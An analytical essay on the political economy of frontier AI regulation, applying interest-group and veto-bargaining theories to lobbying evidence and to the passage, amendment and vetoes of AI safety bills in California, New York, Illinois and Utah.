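Legislators settle most of a law's details between elections, when few voters are watching. A lobbyist can ask for a higher compute threshold or a shorter audit without openly opposing safety, and most voters will never hear of it. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s over when organised groups win such changes. Some of their theories predict that AI companies will weaken the rules, while others predict that the largest companies will want strict ones.

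### Why five firms can outweigh 100 million people

Suppose a rule would be worth $10 to each of 100 million people and would cost each of five firms $100 million. The public would gain $1 billion, twice the $500 million the firms would lose. Suppose also that a $1 million campaign by either side can shift the chance of passage by 5 percentage points.

- A firm that pays for the whole campaign saves $5 million on average, five times what it spent. It has reason to lobby even though the other four firms benefit for free.
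- The public would gain $50 million on average from its own campaign, at a cost of one cent each. But a person who contributes a cent can expect to get back only about half a millionth of a cent, because everyone else shares the benefit.

The firms therefore lobby and the public doesn't. Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) summarises his advice as predicting political outcomes from the weight of the interest groups on each side and paying less attention to opinion polls. On that view, a poll in which 89 per cent support independent review matters little until somebody organises those people.

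George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry may want regulation because governments can keep out its competitors. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In Sam Peltzman's 1976 model, politicians favour the industry only until another favour would lose them more support from consumers than it gains from companies, so a more attentive public should get stricter rules. Gary Becker (1983) added competition between pressure groups, in which wasteful policies face stronger opposition because their losers lose more than their winners gain. The rule in the example creates more value than it destroys, so it should have better odds under Becker's theory than under Olson's, provided that somebody lobbies for it.

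James Q. Wilson (1980) classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| | A few bear the costs | Many bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **A few benefit** | Interest-group politics: copyright rules that set artists against AI developers | Client politics: audit rules that keep out new developers, so that customers pay more |
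| **Many benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics: safety audits at the expense of five developers | Majoritarian politics: safety inspections that taxpayers fund |

Wilson thought entrepreneurial politics could succeed when a determined campaigner or a scandal roused the public. But an audit law can also count as client politics if it hurts small developers more than large ones. Much of the argument over AI regulation is about which description fits.

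### A race against a growing industry

Callander describes the regulation of a new industry as a race. If policymakers already knew the right rule, they could impose it while the industry was still weak. With AI, they have to learn what harm it does, and they learn most of this once people use it widely. By then the industry has grown and can use its political power to block the rule.

Suppose policymakers have a 10 per cent chance of knowing the right rule after one year and a 90 per cent chance of being able to pass it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 9 per cent. After three years the figures might be 40 and 70 per cent, which gives 28 per cent. After eight years they might be 90 and 10 per cent, which gives 9 per cent again. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why "wait until we know more" can be bad advice even when waiting brings knowledge.

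Other economists have studied how regulators learn about an industry's harms, but without the politics. Callander cites Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who support waiting when regulators can learn about harms in a laboratory, and Gans (2024), who works out when it is better to let an industry grow faster so that its harms show up sooner. Callander adds that the knowledge may arrive too late to be useful.

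An industry's political power depends, in his account, on how many votes it can deliver, directly or indirectly. He names four sources:

- **Numbers:** the votes of people who work in the industry or its supply chain. Frontier developers employ few people themselves, though many businesses sell to them or use their models.
- **Message:** how much sympathy the public has for the industry. For AI companies this is a weakness, to judge by the polls.
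- **Money:** what the industry can spend on politics. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.
- **Coverage:** whether the industry's votes are in places where the electoral system makes them count. Data centres could give AI companies a presence in many districts, but voters there have often opposed them.

By this measure, the AI industry's strength is mainly its money, and the political committees that its executives and investors funded had mixed results in 2026. The industry could gain on the other three counts if AI creates many jobs or people come to depend on it.

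Callander proposes two kinds of remedy. The first is to make it harder for companies to turn wealth into political influence, for instance by giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong. A legislature could create a new agency, which he thinks would be less prone to capture, or clearly designate an existing one so that companies can't shop around for a friendlier regulator. The second is to shape the industry so that no firm combines all the sources of power. Regulation could keep the richest companies separate from those with many employees and a popular cause, and rival firms might then lobby against one another.

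Both remedies would have to be adopted in time. Congress would need to set up the agency while it still could, and the Senate's 60-vote requirement, which Callander expects to protect the agency later, also makes it harder to create. He also warns that the first companies in a market can lobby for technical standards that suit their own products. A law that wrote one developer's safety tests into the audit would favour that developer, and newcomers would have to copy its approach even if a safer one existed.

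### What companies tell the regulator

Callander hopes that competing AI firms would reveal more of what they know when they lobby. His earlier paper with Hongyi Li, *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (2024), gives some reason to doubt this. It models a regulator who has to approve or refuse a new technology and can't check what firms say about it.

In the model, an incumbent firm sells the best existing product. If the regulator approves the technology, each firm develops a new product of random quality, and the best one takes the whole market. Firms know these qualities in advance. The regulator wants a good product but fears a harmful one, and each firm recommends the decision that would earn it the most.

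An incumbent without rivals tells the regulator the truth, because it profits only if its new product is better than its old one. Rivals earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology. A rival that would win the market therefore recommends approval even if its product is harmful, so the regulator can't learn about quality from its advice. An incumbent facing rivals still never recommends a harmful product, but it conceals a good technology that would let a rival take its market.

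A regulator who is very afraid of harm will therefore approve the technology only on the incumbent's advice. Suppose *n* firms compete, and each firm's new product has a chance *F* of being worse than the existing one. At least one new product is better with probability 1 − *F*^*n*, but the incumbent makes the best one only one time in *n*. The regulator therefore approves with probability (1 − *F*^*n*)/*n*. If *F* is one half, the results are:

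| Firms | Chance that some new product is better | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

More competition makes the technology more valuable but less likely to be approved. A regulator who approves by default makes the opposite mistake of approving too readily, because she refuses only if no firm asks for approval. With many rivals, at least one almost always asks, whether or not its product is safe.

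Callander and Li compare their result with the history of FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, which dominated AM radio, told the American communications regulator that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. The regulator restricted FM, which then took more than a decade longer to spread. An official who feared harm had good reason to listen to the incumbent, so RCA didn't need to bribe anyone. A regulator may even protect a monopoly because that serves the public best, though outsiders would suspect capture.

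The model applies to technologies that are hard to withdraw and that regulators can't test on a small scale, and only where firms offer claims without proof. This supports audits and compute reporting, which replace some of the claims with evidence. The case for the lightest audits is weaker, because a dishonest company can still hide things from the auditor. Callander and Li suggest other ways to get better information, such as delaying rivals' entry or letting a rival take over the incumbent, but these would change the market far more than an audit does.

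### Why a developer might ask for audits

A developer that supports audits may hope to raise its rivals' costs. A yearly audit costing $1 million would take 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million. A law that exempts small developers removes the large company's advantage over start-ups. The large company might still gain an advantage over a rival of its own size if it already admits auditors and the rival would have to delay its products to do so.

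The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests that companies also support regulation because they expect something worse if they stay out of the debate. A company that considers some law inevitable would rather help write it. It might also accept a fairly demanding national law to avoid following different rules in each state. Compliance can also help in court, since a developer that passed an official audit can argue after an accident that it took proper care.

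Audits can also protect a company's reputation. Any developer can promise to be careful, but a careless one would find it harder to pass an audit, so a careful developer gains from being audited.

Finally, a developer may be sincerely worried about safety. Its managers might want to spend three more months on safety tests but fear that a competitor would use the time to take their customers. They would then want a law that imposed the same delay on everyone. Both concern and commercial interest would lead the company to support such a law, so its support can't show which matters more.

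The details of what a company asks for are more informative.

| Motive | What the developer would favour | What it would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Duties that it already meets; thresholds that cover smaller firms | Exemptions for small firms |
| One national rule | A federal law that displaces state laws | Stricter state laws |
| Legal protection | A defence in court for firms that pass an audit | Full liability on top of audits |
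| Real concern | Thorough inspections and a well-funded agency | Loopholes, even those it could use |

A developer that wants a good reputation could favour almost anything in the table, as long as its customers approve.

### Two opposite charges of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry. R Street bases its warning about AI on the economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, which takes its name from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops were closed. In R Street's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers.

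R Street accepts that many of the people who warn about AI are sincere, but argues that their warnings give politicians a respectable reason to pass rules that protect large companies, and that legislators then rely on those companies' experts to write the definitions. The developers have a motive to seek such rules, since prices for AI models of a given quality have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023 and new firms keep catching up. But R Street doesn't identify a rule that an AI developer obtained in this way.

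*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion and also cites capture as a reason to avoid laws written specifically for AI. Dickinson would mostly leave the technology to existing law on matters such as fraud, contracts and compensation for harm. R Street prefers private oversight by insurers, standards bodies and similar organisations, arguing that a careless overseer would lose its customers' trust. It offers credit-rating agencies as a model. The example weakens its case, because before the 2008 financial crisis these agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments and were paid by the banks that sold them.

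Supporters of frontier AI laws reply that most of these laws apply only to the largest developers. A start-up that trains its models with far fewer than 10^26 operations would have no audit to pay for, so the costs would fall on the large companies suspected of backing regulation to hold back smaller competitors. This reply is convincing as long as the threshold stays high, but it is weaker against the worry that companies will shape the content of the audits.

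Other critics think capture mostly makes AI rules weaker. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 ways companies can influence regulation, including lobbying, private meetings with regulators, research funding and jobs for former officials. They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles, often alongside claims that regulation stifles innovation or creates red tape. They also cite the code of practice for general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act. Industry took part in drafting it, and successive drafts weakened the human rights protections until they were optional.

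Birhane and colleagues stress that they did not measure how much capture occurs. A count from news articles depends on what journalists choose to report, and they may find companies' efforts to weaken rules more newsworthy than efforts to shape them. Both charges can also be true of the same company, which could support an audit requirement that its rivals would struggle to meet while asking legislators to remove the agency's power to stop a release.

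### What companies have asked for

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan and received 10,068. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 selected submissions closely and used a language model to classify the full set. They found that the industry generally wanted little regulation and a federal law to override state rules. The large AI laboratories and internet platforms mostly argued for faster development, while older technology suppliers more often emphasised responsible use. Hardly any company argued for safety measures; Anthropic was the notable exception. These findings are evidence against the view that large developers want strict rules to protect themselves, since developers who wanted such rules would probably have requested them when the government asked for advice.

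This counts against the bootlegger theory for most of the industry, although the setting exaggerates the result. The White House requested the comments after ordering officials to remove barriers to American AI leadership, so a company that wanted audits had little reason to say so. Carvão and colleagues' classification is also crude in places. Their "civil society" category includes trade associations, banks and individual citizens, so it is hard to tell what organised supporters of safety rules wanted.

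Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs that companies win over regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that nobody else can match, as some scholars fear. They counted the sources cited in each of 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses sent the most comments, 709, but for a given length they cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many as businesses, and universities 2.4 times.

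Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. Firms may be leaving the detailed legal argument to their associations, which would fit Olson's account of a small group that is able to act together.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But a long list of sources doesn't make a comment persuasive, and they couldn't test the comments' effect because many of the proposals haven't led to rules. They cite a study by Love (2026) of 854 federal rules on all subjects, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also make their case in private meetings without having to cite sources.

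Developers had to take sides on a specific text when California legislators considered SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported it. In July 2024, Anthropic offered its support if legislators removed a planned new agency and limited the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators largely made these changes, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) attributes the veto to intense lobbying by technology companies, though the governor may have had his own reasons for agreeing with them.

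Three of the companies that SB 1047 would supposedly have protected tried to stop it, which is hard to reconcile with a simple "bootlegger" explanation, in which companies support regulation because they profit from it. Anthropic may have been motivated by commercial interest, since it had already published a safety policy and would have spent less on compliance than a company without one, and it may also have been worried about the risks. Anthropic was the developer most favourable to regulation, but it helped to make the bill less strict. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a later California bill that relied on published safety plans and incident reports and did not require outside audits.

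Lobbying disclosures give only limited evidence of whether a company wants stricter or looser enforcement. American companies must report each quarter roughly how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they raise, but not which side they take or how much they spend on each subject. If one developer spent $1 million lobbying for compulsory audits and another spent the same amount lobbying against them, both would report the same total. Callander would expect an AI company's spending to rise as the industry grows, but a rise is equally consistent with the company starting to campaign for stricter rules. *Introduction*, by Agrawal, Gans and colleagues, which opens the volume containing Callander's chapter, lists lobbying expenditure among the data needed to understand AI's political effects. To test the theories, researchers would have to match the spending with the amendments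 each company requested.

### Organised supporters of strict rules

Unorganised citizens take little part in official consultations on AI. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Spreadsheets for Public Concerns about AI are Getting Lost in Translation* reports that in each of three countries, less than 1 per cent of the population answered official calls for comment on AI, and that policymakers didn't seem responsive to those who did. In the United States, the 10,068 comments on the AI Action Plan amount to about one for every 34,000 people. Most individuals who comment write very little. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 submissions of less than two pages, 8,327 of them from individuals.

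Olson's theory allows for exceptions, in which someone who cares enough about a cause may pay for everyone else, as the donors behind AI safety groups do. In the example of the five firms, one donor who valued the whole public's gain would be willing to spend $1 million to add 5 percentage points to the rule's chances. Safety groups therefore depend on a few rich supporters. Some of their allies' money also comes from an AI developer, which makes the groups easier to accuse of serving that developer.

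Non-governmental organisations may be losing influence. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, they were in a strong position in late 2022, when they and the AI companies broadly agreed on the need for guardrails. Companies and governments have since withdrawn from joint discussions, leaving the organisations isolated.

Trade unions solve Olson's problem in another way. People join them for better pay and protection at work, and the union can then use its members' fees and votes on other issues. Professional associations can do the same. But these groups have their own reasons to want AI regulation. An animator and the owner of a small entertainment business, whose comments Tran and colleagues excluded as near-duplicates, complained in almost the same words that AI companies wanted special exemptions from copyright law. Such a campaign can burden developers without strengthening audits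 or monitoring.

Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay about an early version of SB 1047, gives a hypothetical example of how an interest group could make enforcement stricter. A state creates an agency to prevent AI catastrophes, and no catastrophe happens. Parents start to teach their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' union asks politicians to act. The agency has no authority over education, but it regulates the models that parents are using and needs the politicians' goodwill for its budget. So it examines the developers' safety documents more closely, demands internal records and perhaps goes to court. The legislature rewards it with more staff and wider powers.

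The essay presents this as a hypothetical, and a teachers' union need not behave that way. The scenario adds to Olson's theory, in which the danger is usually that rules will be too weak, by showing how an organised group could make enforcement stricter for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. A reader of the essay replied that having no such agency could be worse, because legislators would still want to act after a scandal and might write broader rules in a panic, under pressure from the same groups.

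## How state legislatures and governors set the terms

By the end of 2026, three American states, California, New York and Illinois, had laws that set safety duties for the largest frontier developers. Each law needed a majority in both legislative chambers and then the governor's signature. This makes the governor a veto player, someone whose consent is needed to change the law, so legislators who want strict rules have to consider a possible veto when they write the bill.

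### Bargaining under a veto

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of this kind of bargaining in 1978. One side, called the setter, makes an offer, and the other side can only accept it or keep the status quo. Romer and Rosenthal were describing officials who propose a public budget to voters. In lawmaking, the legislature is the setter and the governor can sign or veto.

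Suppose strictness runs from 0, which means no law, to 10. The legislature wants 8, the governor wants 4, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own favourite. No law and a bill at 8 are both 4 steps from what the governor wants, so he will sign any bill up to 8. The legislature therefore sends him a bill at 8, or at 7.9 if he vetoes bills that he likes no better than no law.

More generally, if the status quo *s* is below the level *g* that a governor wants, the governor will sign any bill up to 2*g* − *s*.

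| Governor wants | Status quo | Strictest bill the governor signs | What a legislature that wants 8 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No law |

A governor who wants rules only half as strict as the legislature does may thus have to accept the legislature's full bill, because a veto would leave nothing in place. But the third row shows that a stricter status quo can lead to a weaker law. If a governor believes that developers' voluntary safety policies already achieve some of what the bill would, he has less to lose from a veto, so the legislature has to offer him a weaker bill.

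The result also depends on who proposes the text. If the governor could propose it and the legislature could only accept it or have no law, he would propose 4. The legislature would accept, since 4 is closer to 8 than 0 is.

Legislators don't always know what a governor will sign. Suppose they think there is a 60 per cent chance that he wants 4 and a 40 per cent chance that he wants 2, and they count each step away from 8 as a loss of 1. A bill at 4 is sure to pass, for a loss of 4. A bill at 8 brings no loss if he signs it and a loss of 8 if he vetoes it, which averages 3.2. They therefore send the bill at 8, with a 40 per cent chance of a veto. If he vetoes it, they come back with a bill at 4.

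A governor who wants 4 might take advantage of this by vetoing the first bill. Legislators may then conclude that he wants 2 and send him a bill at 4. In the meantime there is no law, but he dislikes that no more than a law at 8. A veto is therefore poor evidence of how strict a law the governor would have tolerated.

Legislators can sometimes override a veto. In California, this takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers and rarely happens, according to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*.

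### California's two attempts

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and SB 53 in January 2025. The votes in the table come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* for SB 1047 and LegiScan's *CA SB53* for SB 53.

| Stage | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, first vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly privacy committee | 8–0 | 10–0 in July, 12–1 in September |
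| Assembly appropriations committee | 11–3 | 11–1 |
| Assembly | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Senate, final text | 30–9 | 29–8 |
| Governor | Vetoed, 29 September 2024 | Signed, 29 September 2025 |

SB 1047 was the more ambitious bill. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), it would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and admit outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee developers.

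Legislators amended the bill ten times, both strengthening and weakening it. The Senate approved it in May 2024, and amendments in the Assembly's privacy committee added the audit duty in June (see the committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). In August, after talks with the industry, legislators weakened the bill. Besides making the changes Anthropic had asked for, they replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, according to Tech Policy Press.

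Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill. The Senate had passed the final text with 30 votes, three more than the 27 needed for an override, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the 54 needed there. The legislature never overrode the veto.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered too little in one respect and too much in another. He argued that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also said the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

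A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which selects developers by computing power and revenue and leaves out small, specialised models. His complaint about coverage is therefore unlikely to have decided the veto. The difference in what the bills required seems a better explanation. He may also have changed his mind, since he commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues in the same month as the veto, and SB 53 followed many of its recommendations.

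The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, when it was a much smaller bill. The Assembly later added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and by July the bill also required outside audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes legislators then made to answer opponents' concerns. They removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the main duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. They narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the law's coverage by regulation, so any change to coverage now has to go through the legislature.

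The committee called the result "a very light-touch approach". A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for the framework's content. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but the law doesn't require it to use any.

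Business groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce were still listed as opponents in September. In the setter model, the legislature sent Newsom a bill at 8, learned that he would refuse it, and came back with one nearer 3. The model can't show whether he would have signed a bill at 4, such as one that kept the audits, because the legislature never sent him one.

### New York's governor makes a counter-offer

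New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. PYMNTS reports that IBM and Meta opposed the bill, arguing that small developers could not cope with it, and that its sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that it would apply only to companies that spent at least $100 million on training.

The bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. New York's governors often bargain this way, which gives them nearly the power of an agenda setter, because legislators who reject the changes risk a veto.

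The amended law looks much more like California's. It covers large developers above the same thresholds, does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model, and sets maximum fines at a tenth of the original ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the amended law requires no audits and, unlike California's, does not protect whistleblowers. It is stricter than California's on serious incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and on repeated violations, which can cost $3 million instead of $1 million.

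An earlier version of the New York bill included audits. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described bills in New York and Illinois that would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits. A year later, neither state had enacted such a requirement, though Illinois's governor was about to sign one into law.

### Illinois adds an audit

SB 315 dates from January 2025, but its original text was unrelated to the later law. An amendment replaced the entire text in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The 11–0 committee vote in March 2025 was therefore on the original text.

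The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, filed the new text on 11 May, and both chambers had passed it by the end of the month. The vote was 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

At the first committee hearing, the Illinois Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments a week later set out who could audit, what an audit had to include and how auditors should protect confidential material. The amendments also delayed the audits by a year, to 2028. Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that supports AI regulation, had all asked for changes. After the amendments, Curran became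 one of the bill's sponsors.

TechNet continued to object that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of AI start-ups, called the audits an expensive requirement for firms with few or no lawyers. A start-up would need an auditor only if it earned more than $500 million a year, but Kudon replied that, with the industry growing so fast, $500 million "is actually not that much money".

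The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor with relevant technical expertise every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, though the developer may require the auditor to view them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

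The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which chiefly requires it to publish a framework and follow it. The audit does not assess the framework's quality, so a developer that promises little could pass easily. The developer may also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the audit is less independent than Brundage and colleagues want for their third level of audit.

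The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. That is probably enough to deter developers from skipping the audit itself. They have to publish the result, so a missing audit is easy to notice. A developer that skipped three yearly audits could be fined $7 million, while three of the lightest audits would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million by Brundage and colleagues' estimates.

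The same penalty does much less to deter developers from breaking the framework. Suppose a developer has promised three more weeks of safety tests, and each week of delay costs it $50 million in sales. Breaking the promise would save it $150 million and bring a penalty of at most $1 million, so even if it were certain to be punished, it would not comply unless it also feared losing customers.

### Utah's bill and the White House

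HB 286, Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, had much the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as the laws in the three Democratic states. It would have gone further than those laws by requiring a child protection plan for popular chatbots that children were likely to use and by allowing whistleblowers to sue.

The bill passed a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to state Senate majority leader Kirk Cullimore that the administration was "categorically opposed" to it, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast.

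The White House can't veto a state bill, but it could still influence Republican legislators, who might want the president's goodwill or fear his opposition in a primary. In the setter model, this adds another player who wants 0. The timing makes the letter a plausible cause of the bill's failure, but bills also fail because a session runs out of time or because senators never liked them. Democratic legislators in Illinois had less reason to worry about the president's opinion, but their bill also had strong Republican support, so party alone doesn't explain the difference between the states.

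### California's laws on auditors

In 2026 California's legislators took up audits again, this time with two measures on the auditors themselves. SB 813 tells a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. The Transparency Coalition, which supported the measures, counts both among the year's new laws in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The article also describes a Virginia law, HB 797, that orders a study of how the state could license auditors.

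These laws address TechNet's complaint that there were no standards or certificates for auditors, but none of them requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. If legislators agree on who may audit and how, a later bill requiring audits will be harder to attack as unworkable.

A register of auditors can also work against strict enforcement. If registration is slow or expensive, there will be fewer auditors, and a handful of firms that depend on the same few developers for income may hesitate to criticise them. Established auditors would have an interest in keeping their numbers small, much as Stigler argued about other regulated trades. The standards matter a great deal, and SB 813 leaves them to working groups in which the industry can take part.

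Illinois did the opposite and imposed the duty before anyone had set standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said that small specialist firms and the large accounting companies could already do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). That is plausible for a check on whether a company follows its own framework, which is closer to ordinary compliance auditing than to testing a model.

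### The four bills compared

The table covers the four bills on developers' duties that passed both chambers. It leaves out HB 286, which never reached a final vote, and SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed 2024 | In force January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
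| Covered | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Above 10^26; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Above 10^26 and $500 million in revenue, as amended | Above 10^26; main duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
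| Maximum penalty | For breaches that cause harm or an imminent threat, 10% of the model's training-compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Final vote | Senate 30–9, Assembly 48–16 | Senate 29–8, Assembly 59–7 | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22, before the amendments | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 |

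SB 1047 set the maximum fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing. The later laws cap fines at fixed amounts, which become less of a deterrent every year as models get more expensive and developers earn more.

### What the votes reveal

A lopsided vote can mean that nearly everyone wants a strict law, or that the bill has become too weak to be worth opposing. Suppose 100 legislators' preferred levels of strictness are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and there is currently no law, which counts as 0. Each legislator votes for a bill if it is closer to their preferred level than 0 is. A bill at 8 then gets the votes of everyone who wants more than 4, and passes by 60 to 40. A bill at 4 passes by 80 to 20, and a bill at 2 by 90 to 10, though no legislator's preference has changed. But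 if all 100 legislators wanted between 6 and 10, a bill at 8 would pass unanimously.

Votes on earlier versions of a bill can help show where its stricter provisions failed. In July 2025, when SB 53 still contained audits and larger fines, ten members of the Assembly's privacy committee voted for it and five did not vote. In September, without those provisions, twelve voted for it, one voted against and two did not vote. Weakening the bill may have won over two members, but a majority of the committee had already supported it with the audits included. The stricter version seems to have failed elsewhere, perhaps in private negotiations with the governor's office or opponents.

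A bill in California needs a majority of all members to pass, 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. It is also less likely to make an enemy. SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48–16, a margin of three to one, but another 15 members didn't vote, so about three-fifths of the members supported it.

If SB 53 won support mainly because it was weaker than SB 1047, it should have received clearly more votes. It did in the Assembly, where it got 59 votes to SB 1047's 48, but in the Senate its final text got 29, one fewer than SB 1047. The comparison is rough, partly because the November 2024 election changed some of the members.

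Many of the most lopsided votes were on earlier versions of the bills. The California Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53 before the bill regulated developers' safety practices. When it came back with those duties, eight senators voted against it, including at least five who had voted for the earlier text. In New York, the large majorities of June 2025 approved fines and a ban on dangerous releases that were later removed at Hochul's request. Those majorities suggest that legislators were willing to go further than the law now does, although some may have voted for a strict bill because they expected the governor to soften it.

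Illinois is the best example of real agreement on audits. The House voted 110–0 for SB 315 with the audits still in it, though amendments had clarified and delayed them. Two days earlier, 29 members had voted against suspending a procedural rule for House bills about to go through committee. The House has 118 seats, so at least 21 of those 29 must have voted for SB 315, and their objection was probably to the procedure or to something else on the agenda.

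Even in Illinois, other states had already weakened some of the terms. Illinois legislators adopted fines that New York had cut by 90% and a $500 million threshold that California had raised from $100 million. Their bill never contained a ban on releasing dangerous models, so they did not have to fight over one. The unanimous vote is good evidence that legislators accepted yearly compliance audits, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted the rest of SB 1047.

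Roll calls also leave out bills that leaders never bring to a vote. HB 286 had not lost a vote when it died. Counting failed bills can mislead in the opposite direction. Illinois General Assembly records show that *SB3312*, a bill with the same name as the new law, went back to a Senate committee on 22 May 2026. It would count as a defeat for AI regulation, even though the Senate had passed SB 315, which had much the same content, the day before.

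### Whether the laws became stricter

The laws that governors signed became slightly stricter with each new state. New York shortened the reporting deadline and raised the fine for repeated violations, and Illinois added audits. Connecticut complicates this pattern because it adopted a narrower law, which Tam describes as focused on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks. The bills that legislatures passed became less strict after SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, and have only partly regained that strictness. Four states are too few to establish a trend, especially since lawmakers in each watched what the others did.

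Some of the similarity is plain copying. Illinois's law requires a developer's framework to cover the same ten topics as SB 53, in almost the same words, and defines catastrophic risk almost identically. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* treats this kind of copying as the spread of a mistake from state to state. Legislators also have better reasons to copy. A text that has already got past one governor and one set of lobbyists takes less work to write and is easier to defend, and copying it gives developers fewer different rules to follow.

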